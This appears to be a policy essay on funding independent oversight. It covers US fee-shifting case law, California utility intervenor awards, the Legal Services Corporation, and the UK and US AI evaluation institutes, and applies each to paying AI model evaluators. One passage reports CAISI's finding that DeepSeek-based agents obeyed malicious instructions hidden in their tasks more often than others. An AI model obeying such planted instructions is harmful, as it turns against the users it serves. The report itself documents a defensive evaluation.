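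In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), seven justices held that the drivers had not prevailed. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a preliminary injunction rests only on a prediction of who will win, which can be wrong. In an earlier case, protesters won an injunction that let them form a peace sign in the nude on a Florida beach, but lost the case once the judge had fully considered the law. Roberts also wanted a simple rule that would prevent long disputes over fees.

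This rule went further than it needed to, although a simple rule does save time. The Court had already refused fees to plaintiffs who won an injunction and later lost the case, but no court ever overturned the drivers' injunction. All eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions. The new rule denies fees even to people who need only a temporary order, such as protesters who want to march on a particular Saturday. Engstrom and Jeon (2025) note in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Lackey v. Stinnie* that the rule applies even when the injunction gives the plaintiffs "concrete, irreversible relief".

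Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in her dissent that the official in charge of licences had lobbied for the repeal partly because it would end the lawsuit, "relieving the Department from continuing to incur costly legal fees". The majority called the danger of such tactics speculative and said they could work only in a few cases, since a claim for damages keeps a lawsuit alive and a defendant must show that the old conduct is very unlikely to return.

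Governments and advocacy groups took sides according to their interests rather than their party. The Biden administration, whose agencies are often defendants, supported Virginia. Law360's *Justices Limit 'Prevailing Party' Status For Atty Fees* reports that groups from the ACLU to the conservative Alliance Defending Freedom warned that a narrower definition of "prevailing party" would hurt their finances.

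If one more of the firm's wins ends after a preliminary injunction, the firm collects only three fees, or $900,000, against costs of $2 million, even though it won seven of its ten cases. The real number of unpaid wins could be much lower, and Law360 reports wide disagreement over how often preliminary injunctions settle such cases. But even one unpaid win would put the firm in deficit, because it would have only $100,000 to spare if all seven were paid.

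### What public interest groups said about *Buckhannon*

The Court had dismissed the fear that *Buckhannon* would discourage good lawsuits as "entirely speculative and unsupported by any empirical evidence". Albiston and Nielsen tried to supply some evidence with a 2004 survey of public interest law groups. They compiled a list of 4,588 organisations, drew 1,200 at random and removed those that did not fit their definition. Of the remaining 270, 221 (82%) took part, a high response rate for a survey of organisations.

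The researchers asked each group whether *Buckhannon* had made it easier or harder to pursue its goals, or had made no difference. Thirty-five percent said harder, and only one group said easier. Many of the rest had little fee income to lose. A quarter of the groups that reported no effect received no income from fees, and some mainly defended clients against eviction or debt collection.

The groups that reported harm were mostly the ones the dissenters would have expected. Some kinds of work raised the odds considerably, even after the researchers allowed for a group's size and whether its cases could earn fees:

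- The odds were more than ten times higher for groups that worked on civil rights, the environment or poverty.
- They were more than seven times higher for groups that said recent Supreme Court rulings on states' immunity from lawsuits had also hurt them.
- A group that spent 80% of its legal effort on cases meant to change the law had nearly three times the odds of one that spent 20%.

Odds ratios like these sound larger than the differences in percentages behind them. For example, if 20% of one kind of group reported harm, seven times the odds would mean that about 64% of the other kind did, which is just over three times the percentage.

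The researchers used the question about states' immunity to identify groups that sue state governments. Such groups often cannot claim damages, so the state can end the case by changing its policy. But the question also asked about harm from Supreme Court decisions. A group that tends to blame the Court for its difficulties might well have complained about both, so this result is less persuasive than the one about cases meant to change the law.

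Conservative groups were about as likely as others to report harm. Some groups said they now held out for a court judgment in cases they would once have settled, because they needed the fee to pay their staff. Others had become less willing to take certain cases or had trouble finding outside lawyers to help.

All of these answers come from groups that wanted the old rule back. The survey did not measure how much money they had lost or how many clients they had turned away, and Albiston and Nielsen make no claim about the size of the effect. But groups with little exposure to the ruling mostly said it made no difference, so the answers are hard to explain as grumbling. The survey is reasonable evidence that *Buckhannon* discouraged some lawsuits. The majority in *Lackey* said only that a survey of groups reporting on themselves "does not change our minds".

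### Where the fees survived

After *Buckhannon*, some plaintiffs can still recover fees when their opponent gives in. Courts still apply the catalyst theory to environmental laws that allow fees whenever "appropriate", because those laws don't contain the words "prevailing party". California's highest court kept the theory for fees under state law.

Congress also restored it for the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand documents from federal agencies. After *Buckhannon*, an agency could refuse a valid request for years, release the documents just before judgment and avoid paying the requester's legal fees. The amended act allows fees when a lawsuit leads to "a voluntary or unilateral change in position by the agency". Senator Russ Feingold twice proposed a similar change for all federal laws, but neither bill got out of committee.

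### How independent fee income is

Under fee-shifting, the losing opponent pays the fees and a judge sets the amount, so a foundation that dislikes the case cannot block the payment. A group can also earn fees for a cause that no donor supports, as long as it can find a client with a winning case.

Judges and legislators can change the fee rules for every group at once, and some attempts have been politically motivated. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a law that would have barred public interest groups' staff lawyers from recovering fees. It failed, but in 1996 Congress imposed a similar ban on federally funded legal aid groups. A group that relies on the Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976 has no substitute if the Supreme Court changes what "prevailing party" means, whereas a group with ten donors can survive the loss of one.

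The defendant also has some control over whether the lawyers get paid. It can offer a settlement that doesn't cover their fees, or end the case by changing its policy. Lawyers can still criticise the defendant after either tactic, but they may find the next case harder to afford.

Fees also arrive late. The Virginia drivers sued in 2016, and the Supreme Court did not decide until 2025 that their lawyers would get no fee from the state. A large firm can cover the costs of a case for years, but a nonprofit with seven lawyers needs grants or donations in the meantime. Fees can make a donor's money go further, since a firm that recovers half its costs can bring twice as many cases with the same grant, but they are much less suitable as a group's only income.

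### What an AI version would need

A law that made AI companies pay for evaluations in the same way would have to provide three things.

A fee-shifting statute for AI would first need to give someone the right to sue, such as an evaluator, a customer or a member of the public affected by an AI system. In federal court, the plaintiff would also have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the danger is a disaster that hasn't happened. The Freedom of Information Act avoids much of this difficulty because a person who requests a document and doesn't get it has already been injured. A right to demand a lab's safety test results might work similarly.

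A plaintiff would also have to prove a violation. A test showing that a model can help someone break into computer networks would be no use in court unless a law forbade releasing such a model or required the lab to take precautions. It would be easier to prove that a lab had skipped a test the law required, or had published a false account of one. A fee-shifting law would therefore pay for checking whether labs met specific legal duties, but it would do little to fund open-ended research into what models can do.

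Finally, the statute would have to let courts award the cost of the evaluation and explicitly mention evaluators' time and computing power. After *Alyeska*, a federal judge can't make a lab pay just because the judge thinks testing its AI system is important. A clause about lawyers' fees wouldn't be enough either, because courts generally need separate authority to make the losing side pay for expert witnesses.

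A fee statute for AI evaluation should also avoid the words "prevailing party", or define them generously. A lab facing defeat could publish the missing test results or withdraw the model a week before judgment. Under *Buckhannon*, the evaluator would then recover no legal fees, even though its suit had forced the lab to act. Using the Freedom of Information Act's wording would prevent this.

Even under a well-written statute, an evaluator paid only when a lab turned out to have broken the law would have a strong reason to find that it had. Paying lawyers only when they win does little harm, because they are supposed to want their clients to win. It would be safer for a law firm to pay the evaluator a fixed rate, whatever the tests showed, and recover the cost from the lab if the case succeeded. The firm would then bear the risk of losing and would need another source of money to pay for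 the tests.

Such lawsuits might be valuable mainly for the access they would provide. Discovery could give the plaintiff the lab's internal documents and perhaps let the plaintiff's experts test the model, which no evaluator can now demand. But the tests would come after someone suspected a violation, and often after the lab had replaced the model.

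## Paying outside experts in regulatory proceedings

A lawyer who doubts a company's figures can question its witnesses, but usually needs an economist or an engineer to show what the right figures are. In the 1970s, public interest lawyers mostly had to find experts who would work for free. Fee-shifting statutes were of limited help because many cover only lawyers' fees.

### Why a lawyer's fee doesn't cover an expert

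In 1986 Pennsylvania changed what it paid hospitals under Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans. A West Virginia hospital near the border, which treated many Pennsylvanians, sued over the new rates. It hired a national accounting firm and three doctors who specialised in hospital finance, and it won. The trial judge found the experts' work "essential" and ordered Pennsylvania to pay more than $100,000 for it, in addition to the lawyers' fees.

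An appeals court cancelled the payment for the experts, except for the standard witness fee of $30 a day in court. The Supreme Court agreed in *West Virginia University Hospitals, Inc. v. Casey* (1991). The 1976 civil rights fees act mentions only "a reasonable attorney's fee". Justice Scalia counted at least 34 other federal statutes that explicitly cover both lawyers and expert witnesses, and reasoned that Congress would not have mentioned experts separately if a lawyer's fee already included them.

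The hospital replied that Congress would have included experts in the 1976 act if it had thought about them. Scalia said the Court had to apply the words Congress had passed. His reading is convincing, but the result is odd. A lawyer who spends fifty hours learning hospital accounting can bill the losing side for all fifty, while an accountant who could do the same analysis in ten hours can recover almost nothing from that side. Kaufman argued in *Choosing the Insidious Path* that the ruling blocked access to the courts for people who could not afford experts.

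Congress responded within months with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let courts award expert fees in cases about job discrimination and racial discrimination in contracts. The Act did not cover most civil rights suits against state officials, the kind the hospital had brought.

The same problem came up in *Arlington Central School District Board of Education v. Murphy* (2006). The parents of a disabled student had won a case against their school district and wanted it to pay for their educational consultant. They had better evidence than the hospital of what Congress wanted. When Congress added lawyers' fees to the special education law in 1986, the committee wrote in its report that the term included experts' fees and the cost of necessary tests. The parents still lost, six to three. Education Week (2006) reported that states had accepted federal money under the law, and that the majority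 held Congress had not "unambiguously" warned them they would owe experts' fees.

A law on AI evaluation could borrow wording from the Equal Access to Justice Act, which covers the reasonable cost of "any study, analysis, engineering report, test, or project" that a court finds necessary to a party's case. But the Act pays only after a successful lawsuit. Some regulators pay outside experts without a lawsuit.

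### California's payments in utility cases

Most American electricity and gas companies have a local monopoly, so a state commission decides what they may charge. The commission holds hearings that resemble trials, with sworn testimony and expert witnesses. These companies can recover the cost of their lawyers and experts through customers' bills, even when they are arguing for higher rates.

Thirteen states have programmes that also pay some intervenors, the outside groups that join these cases, according to *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund, which itself takes part in utility cases, co-published the study. The California Public Utilities Commission has run the largest programme since 1981.

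A group qualifies in California if it represents utility customers and can show "significant financial hardship". A group that isn't poor can meet this test by showing that each member has much less at stake than the case would cost. In 2010, for example, one group compared an average household's utility bill with the roughly $150,000 it expected to spend. This makes the problem of the power plant's filter a legal test. The test is easy to pass. *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), the California State Auditor's review of five years of awards, reports that a former head of the programme told the auditor the commission had kept it easy on purpose.

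The group files a notice early in the case with an estimate of its costs. After the commission decides the case, the group has 60 days to submit a claim with detailed time records. It must show that it made a "substantial contribution" by citing its testimony or briefs and the parts of the decision that reflect them.

A group can pass this test without winning. The California Public Utilities Commission once rejected a group's argument and still paid for it, because a different point of view had improved its deliberations. But in a 1998 review, the commission turned down a proposal to pay for any contribution made in good faith, saying this would make the standard "meaningless".

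### What one award paid for

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a California consumer group, receives more from the programme than anyone else. In one of its recent cases, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wanted to raise the limits on its spending to connect new customers by more than $3 billion over 2025 and 2026. TURN argued that PG&E had overstated growth and included projects it could not finish in time. In September 2025 the commission allowed increases of about $1.47 billion, adopting TURN's growth rate of 1% a year and its cut-off date for new projects.

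In its *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network for Substantial Contribution* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission awarded TURN the full $289,380 it claimed.

| Work | Hours | Hourly rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lawyer | 184.75 | $555–$600 | $106,631 |
| Staff lawyer serving as the main expert witness | 115.25 | $740–$805 | $89,819 |
| Outside consultant | 79.5 | $750 | $59,625 |
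| Other staff | 110.75 | $100–$680 | $27,559 |
| Preparing the claim, at half rate | 21.75 | $62.50–$300 | $5,746 |

The consultant, Jessica Hecht, had worked at the commission for 22 years, many of them as one of its judges. To justify her rate, TURN cited the commission's study of market pay, in which the median for the most experienced policy analysts was $731 an hour in 2024. The commission found the rate reasonable given her experience, after TURN confirmed that it had paid her that rate. TURN had to pass on everything it received for her work, but it can keep any difference between an award for its own employees' work and their pay, as a nonprofit law firm can under fee-shifting.

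TURN spent almost 19% of its recorded hours on discovery, more than on any other item. It requested data from PG&E, analysed the answers, and used them to show that PG&E had no good evidence for a claim that connecting more customers would hold rates down. The case therefore gave TURN access to PG&E's information and money to examine it, and PG&E had no say in who examined it.

PG&E's customers ultimately cover such awards. In a case about a single company, that company normally pays the award and then recovers the money when the commission adjusts the company's rates. When a case affects a whole industry, the commission pays from fees that utilities collect from customers across the state.

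### Waiting for payment

State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim. It took 195 days to decide TURN's, and TURN had been working on the case since the autumn of 2024. Such a delay was fairly typical. The California State Auditor found that the commission had met the deadline for only 6% of claims between 2008 and 2012, and that 30% of its decisions were more than six months late.

One organisation that often takes part in proceedings told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits an average of 30 months from the opening of a case to payment, and it expects to wait as long before a newly hired lawyer brings in any money. Groups without savings may have to borrow at 9% or 10%. A group that borrowed $60,000 at 10% to pay an expert and waited two years would owe about $12,000 in interest, so it could win its full claim and still lose money. One group brought its banker to a meeting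 with a commissioner to show how serious the problem was.

The commission pays interest on late awards, but too little to solve this problem. On one award of $318,000, the auditor calculated that the correct interest was $560. The commission's accountants had paid $22,100 by mistake.

### Repeat players

Long delays favour established groups. TURN received $12.7 million of the $25.5 million that California awarded between 2008 and 2012, and the ten most successful groups together received 84%. TURN collected 94% of what it claimed, while groups outside the top ten collected 67%.

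This is defensible because utility cases are difficult, and some of the people Westbrook and colleagues interviewed thought the programmes worked best for groups that treated them as a full-time profession. Experienced groups also know which hours the commission will pay for. The auditor found that the programme still reached a wide range of interests, including disabled customers and residents trying to protect a single road. But a good new group can't gain experience if it doesn't survive the first two years.

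### Dependence on the regulator

A group that relies on these awards depends on the agency it is trying to influence. Awards supplied 89% of TURN's revenue in 2011–12. TURN's *Financials* lists $6.6 million in "attorney fees" for the year to June 2025. That was 74% of TURN's income, though the figure may include fees from courts. Members and other donors gave most of the rest.

The commission can reverse its position on whether a group is eligible. The Clean Coalition, which works on renewable energy, had received awards for years before the commission ruled it ineligible in 2018. In a formal objection, the Clean Coalition (2020) said it had repeatedly asked for an updated ruling and that no other party had challenged its eligibility. This is one side of a dispute, but the auditor described a similar case, in which the commission told a group it was ineligible only after the group had finished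 its work and claimed more than $45,000. In Wisconsin, advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that whether environmental groups counted as representing the public had varied with the commissioners' politics.

A group in this position has a reason to avoid offending the commission, although none of this shows that TURN has done so. The group also has some protection, because the commission explains its cuts in writing and groups can ask for a rehearing and then go to court. The cuts are usually modest. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Utility Consumer's Action Network for Substantial Contributions* (2026) awarded another consumer group $93,027.26 of the $110,532.50 it had claimed.

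Companies can also challenge awards. In 2011 AT&T abandoned its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission had ruled. The commission still awarded TURN and another group payment for their work, and AT&T objected that they could not have contributed to a decision the commission never made. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, the California Court of Appeal held in 2016 that groups could be paid without a final decision, but only for work that had contributed to rulings made during the proceeding. The commission then awarded nearly the same amounts, and in 2018 the court criticised it again for not tying them to particular contributions. A company that gives up early can therefore avoid paying some of the fees, whereas under *Buckhannon* it could often avoid paying any.

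Michigan has removed much of the regulator's control over this funding. A separate five-person board awards up to $2.1 million a year of the utilities' money. Its members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups that apply for money. The board approves a group's budget in advance, pays up to 85% of it as the group submits bills, and pays the last 15% after accepting the group's final report. A group therefore knows early whether it will be paid, and the officials who decide the utility case don't decide its income.

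Illinois made the opposite choice in 2021 and paid only groups whose recommendations the commission adopted. This gave groups a reason to make safe arguments, and few applied. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than $6 million but had paid out less than $470,000 that year. Illinois has since relaxed the rule, so a group now qualifies unless the commission finds its participation "immaterial".

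### What customers get for the money

Customers pay for all of this, but the amounts are small. California's awards averaged about $5 million a year, or roughly 14 cents per resident, in the period the auditor studied. In one case the commission awarded $784,000 to a group whose work it estimated had saved customers $354 million.

Such estimates are uncertain because it is hard to know what a commission would have decided without the group. Michigan's board credits two groups with saving $124 million each in the same case, almost certainly counting the same savings twice. TURN was more careful. It said it had helped cut PG&E's spending limits by more than $1.7 billion, but added that the company might never have spent that much. Even so, an award of $289,380 would pay for itself if TURN's work saved customers one five-thousandth of that sum.

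### The Federal Trade Commission and Superfund

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, also used to pay for outsiders to take part when it wrote new rules. A 1975 law let it spend up to $1 million a year on their lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs. To qualify, people had to represent an interest that the FTC would not otherwise hear properly and be unable to afford the costs themselves.

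Consumer groups used the money to support some of the FTC's most disputed proposals, including limits on television advertising to children. Businesses complained that the agency was paying its own supporters. The complaint had some merit, because the FTC both proposed the rules and chose which groups to fund. In 1980 Congress cut the annual limit to $750,000 and capped what any one group could receive. The payments stopped early in the Reagan administration, and Congress repealed the power in 1994. California's programme has probably lasted longer partly because its commission usually judges other people's proposals, and partly because its funding doesn't depend on a yearly vote by legislators.

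The EPA has a more modest scheme for Superfund sites, badly polluted places that it cleans up or orders polluters to clean up. Since 1986 a community group near a site has been able to apply for a technical assistance grant of up to $50,000, with more available at complicated sites. The group uses the grant to hire its own adviser, such as a toxicologist, to explain the official studies and comment on the cleanup plan. The group normally has to cover a fifth of the project's cost, which it can do with volunteers' time. Companies responsible for the pollution and groups they control can't receive a grant.

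The adviser works for the residents and gets paid whether the plan is good or bad, which suits an impartial expert. But $50,000 would buy only about 67 hours of Hecht's time. The group also can't spend the grant on collecting new samples, so its adviser has to rely on data from the EPA or the polluter. An AI evaluator under the same rule could read a lab's safety report but not run the model.

### What this would take for AI

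Paying for contributions to a decision would suit AI evaluators better than fee-shifting, because an evaluator could earn the same money for finding a model safe as for finding it dangerous. Michigan's method looks best. A board with no ties to the labs or the evaluators would approve a test plan and a budget, including the cost of computing power, at the start and pay most of the money as the work went on. It would make the last payment when the evaluator delivered a complete report, whatever the report concluded. The board would need a secure source of money, such as a levy on AI companies, to avoid losing its funding as the FTC programme did.

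This arrangement works only if there is a proceeding for the evaluator to join. PG&E needed the commission's permission to raise its spending limits, so it had to answer TURN's questions. A frontier lab can generally release a model without asking a regulator for permission. Payment also depends on the type of proceeding. The California Legislature wrote its programme for formal proceedings about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, so TURN had to file a separate application to be paid for work on a resolution that the commission issued outside any formal proceeding, as it noted in a later claim (TURN, 2026).

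A licensing system would give evaluators the strongest position, because an agency that can refuse a licence can first require a lab to provide its model and internal documents. The agency, instead of the lab, could also decide what had to stay secret. But the PG&E case took about a year, by which time a lab may have replaced its model. The agency would do better to hold long hearings on a lab's testing and security procedures, which change more slowly, and to give evaluators a fixed period of a few weeks to test each new model.

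Rule-making would need the least new law, since agencies already invite comments on the rules they propose. Evaluators could advise on which tests are reliable and what they cost. But a company doesn't normally have to open its records to people who comment on a rule, so this would pay for evaluators' knowledge without giving them more access. The funding board would also have to be separate from the agency, or companies could repeat the complaint they made about the FTC.

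An inquiry into an accident or a serious misuse of a model could be narrower and faster. The agency would need the power to demand records and to make the lab keep the exact version of the model involved, along with its settings and safeguards. Otherwise, evaluators might have funding and a right to take part but be unable to reproduce what went wrong.

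## Evaluation and legal aid paid for by governments

Payments to intervenors cover one proceeding at a time. A government can also fund outside lawyers permanently, as the United States has since 1965, or employ its own evaluators, as Britain and the United States have done for AI since 2023. None of these bodies needs money from the companies it checks or sues, but all of them depend on politicians, who can cut their funding or tell them to work on something else.

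### How Congress tried to protect legal aid

The Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran President Lyndon Johnson's campaign against poverty, provided the first federal money for legal aid. Governors could veto the office's grants in their states, although its director could override them. One grantee, California Rural Legal Assistance, represented farm workers and in 1967 won a case that blocked Governor Ronald Reagan's cuts to health care for the poor. At the end of 1970 Reagan vetoed its grant, and his staff accused its lawyers of many abuses. Three judges from other states' supreme courts investigated and rejected the charges, and the group kept its funding.

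The dispute strengthened the argument for moving legal aid out of the president's direct control. In July 1974, two weeks before he resigned, President Nixon signed an act creating the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), a private nonprofit that takes no cases but gives grants to local legal aid groups. The president appoints its eleven board members and the Senate confirms them, but no more than six may belong to the same party. The corporation sends its own budget request to Congress. But the act barred legal aid lawyers from using the grants for most cases about abortion, school desegregation and the military draft.

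This design made it hard for a president alone to abolish the corporation. Reagan tried after taking office in 1981. Congress refused, but it cut the budget by a quarter, from $321 million to $241 million. Reagan could also choose the board, and in 1987 its chairman, Clark Durant, called for the corporation to be abolished. The limit of six members from one party prevented an entirely Republican board but still allowed members who opposed the programme.

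### The restrictions of 1996

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, and House leaders planned to phase out the LSC. It survived, but Congress cut its budget from $400 million to $278 million for 1996 and barred groups that took its money from lobbying, bringing class actions, challenging welfare reform laws, representing prisoners in lawsuits, or representing many kinds of immigrants. The groups also lost the right to claim lawyers' fees from a losing opponent, which Congress restored at the end of 2009.

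Congress also stopped the LSC from paying for its support centres. Lawyers at these centres specialised in subjects such as housing or health care and helped local offices with difficult cases. A local office could still defend a tenant against eviction, but it had fewer experts to call when the case raised an unusual point of law.

Supporters of the conditions argued that taxpayers should pay for help with a poor person's own legal problems, and that lawyers who wanted to change the law should find other money. Many people who would never pay for a lawsuit against their own state might accept that arrangement, and it probably helped the corporation survive. But the conditions also applied to money that didn't come from taxpayers.

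Suppose a legal aid office has a budget of $1 million, of which $300,000 comes from the LSC and $700,000 from the state and private donors. The restrictions in the 1974 act applied to the private donations but generally not to money from states and cities. The 1996 rules applied to nearly all of the budget, even though the federal government supplied only 30% of it, so the office could not bring a class action even if a donor offered to pay the whole cost.

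A group can avoid the LSC's restrictions by helping to set up a second organisation that takes no LSC money. The LSC's regulations require the two to be legally separate and to keep their money apart. Separate accounts are not enough, so the LSC also considers whether they have separate staff and offices. In Washington State, the Northwest Justice Project accepted the federal grant and its restrictions, while Columbia Legal Services gave up the grant and kept bringing class actions. This arrangement allows the restricted work to continue, but it means paying for a second set of managers, offices and computers.

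AI evaluators would find such a division harder, because there are few qualified people and a second organisation would need its own staff and secure computers. An evaluator that accepted a modest government grant with conditions like these might have to follow the government's rules in all its work.

### What the Supreme Court struck down

Lawyers, clients, donors and local officials sued over the 1996 rules, and one part of their case reached the Supreme Court as *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001). Under the disputed rule, a legal aid lawyer representing someone who had lost welfare benefits could argue that officials had misapplied the law, but not that the law itself was unconstitutional, even if that was the best argument.

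Five of the nine justices held that this violated the right to free speech. Ten years earlier the Court had allowed the government to stop doctors in a federally funded family planning programme from discussing abortion, reasoning that a government may decide what message it pays for. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legal aid was different because a lawyer speaks for the client, not the government. He added that judges depend on lawyers to raise the relevant arguments, and that Congress could not pay for lawyers while keeping a whole category of arguments out of court.

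Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the rule only limited what the government would pay for, since it did not stop welfare recipients from making the argument through another lawyer. He added that Congress might never have agreed to fund welfare cases without the limit. This objection is serious because a court that removes a condition cannot make Congress keep paying.

The decision left in place the bans on class actions and lobbying, along with the rule that extended them to money from other sources. A lower court had refused to strike these down, and the Supreme Court didn't review that part of the case.

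*Velazquez* would be of limited help to an American evaluator with a federal grant. If Congress paid for tests of whether models can assist hackers but not of whether they discriminate, it would probably be choosing what to fund, which the Court allows. The evaluator would have a better case against a rule that stopped it from publishing donor-funded tests. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt its position on prostitution to receive funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. But a rule that let the evaluator publish through a separate affiliate might survive, as the legal aid rules have.

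### Survival on a smaller budget

President Trump's first administration proposed ending the LSC's funding in every budget, and Congress refused each time. His second administration proposed it again. Bureaucracy Times' *Clean Audit, Existential Threat* (2026) reports that Congress gave the LSC $540 million instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the LSC among the bodies that would receive money the following year.

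Opponents have tried to close the corporation for more than forty years but have never had the votes. After inflation, though, its $540 million in funding is worth less than half of what Congress gave it in 1981.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain took the other approach and hired evaluators as government employees. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a £100 million taskforce. Since renamed the AI Security Institute, it is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release, advises ministers and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

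The institute reported in 2025 that it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, a sum that may cover several years.

The institute has used this money well by most accounts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. Some of those people came from the labs, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires know how frontier models work, but they also give a government evaluator the same kind of social ties to the labs that critics see at METR.

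The institute's weakness is that it has no legal power to make a lab hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its access to models before deployment as under threat. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test their newest models before release, despite promises at Sunak's AI summit the previous November. Access later improved, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the number of models tested at more than 30, all "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.

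Members of Parliament have asked repeatedly whether the government will give the institute legal powers. In July 2025 the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can inspect, but it does little about a model that a lab is still using only internally. At an event in Parliament in September 2026, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a legal footing for the institute (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

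The institute publishes many of its tools and methods. In June 2026 it released part of the software behind its evaluations and a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It has disclosed less about individual companies. When it published its first results in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colours instead of names. Anonymous results can show policymakers how fast a risk is growing, but they don't help a customer choose between two products, and they put little pressure on the lab with the worse one.

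Public money also does not guarantee that the public's representatives can question the evaluators. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested almost two months earlier had still not been confirmed.

In February 2025, the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the institute and changed its mission. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the change reflected a broader mandate covering both safety and security. But the government also narrowed the mandate by announcing that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers may have been right to concentrate its staff on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Still, they needed only a press release to remove a subject from the work of the country's main AI evaluator, whereas Congress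 had to pass a law to stop legal aid groups from bringing class actions.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute has had less money and more upheaval. President Biden's administration announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let it test their models before and after release.

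Biden had also used emergency economic powers to make labs report the results of their own safety tests to the government. This gave officials a right to information, though not to the models themselves. The requirement rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would keep working with American labs on voluntary tests, but would also assess foreign systems and resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

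The new priorities soon affected what the centre published. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly published reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. A government that wants its own companies to win has an obvious reason to publicise a foreign rival's faults, though the tests may well have been sound and would be useful to anyone thinking of using DeepSeek.

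Congress allowed CAISI a tiny budget of up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew that amendment and another, which would have removed a cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the centre would still need an appropriation every year.

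The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

### Who could close or redirect each body

The three bodies differ most in how many people would have to agree before someone could change them.

| | Legal Services Corporation | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
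|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | No act of its own; part of a department | No act of its own as of June 2026; part of an agency |
| Who sets the budget | Congress, every year | The government, with Parliament's approval | Congress, every year |
| Who can change the mission | Congress | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who chooses the leaders | A board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms | The government | The Commerce Department |

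Because the LSC was established by its own law, neither Reagan nor Trump could close it, though both wanted to. A similar law would help protect the AI institutes from closure, but it wouldn't protect their budgets and could make bad rules last. Most of the 1996 restrictions on the LSC have survived every change of government since, partly because anyone who wants to lift them has to reopen the argument about whether the LSC should exist.

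Grants to outside organisations also leave the recipients freer to resist government restrictions. When Congress restricted legal aid, the lawyers who received the money could sue, join with donors, or give up the grant and continue elsewhere. Officials at a government institute can resign, but they can't take its models, contracts or security clearances with them. If a minister tells them to stop studying a subject, they will usually comply, and the public may not notice.

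### How nine other fields divide the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how governments check other risky products and systems. They compared nine cases, eight from the United States and one from the European Union:

- aircraft, medical software and radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors
- company accounts, credit ratings and large online platforms

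The cases differ in who writes the tests, collects the evidence and judges it. Government bodies do most of this work in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, where a failure could kill many people, the evidence is sensitive and checking it is expensive. Private auditors do most of it for radio devices and company accounts. There are far too many of these for officials to examine each one, and an undetected fault usually does less harm.

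The researchers apply this pattern to AI and recommend that governments take a direct part in tests that involve dangerous capabilities or need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could do simpler work under government supervision, such as running standard sets of questions or reviewing a lab's management procedures. Governments could accredit these evaluators and penalise poor work. For the most sensitive tests, the researchers suggest teams of officials, government-appointed outside experts and senior lab staff.

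This division is sensible, but Stein and colleagues only described existing arrangements and did not measure how well any of them prevented accidents. A regulator with full legal powers may still hand the checking back to the company if the company has more experts. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

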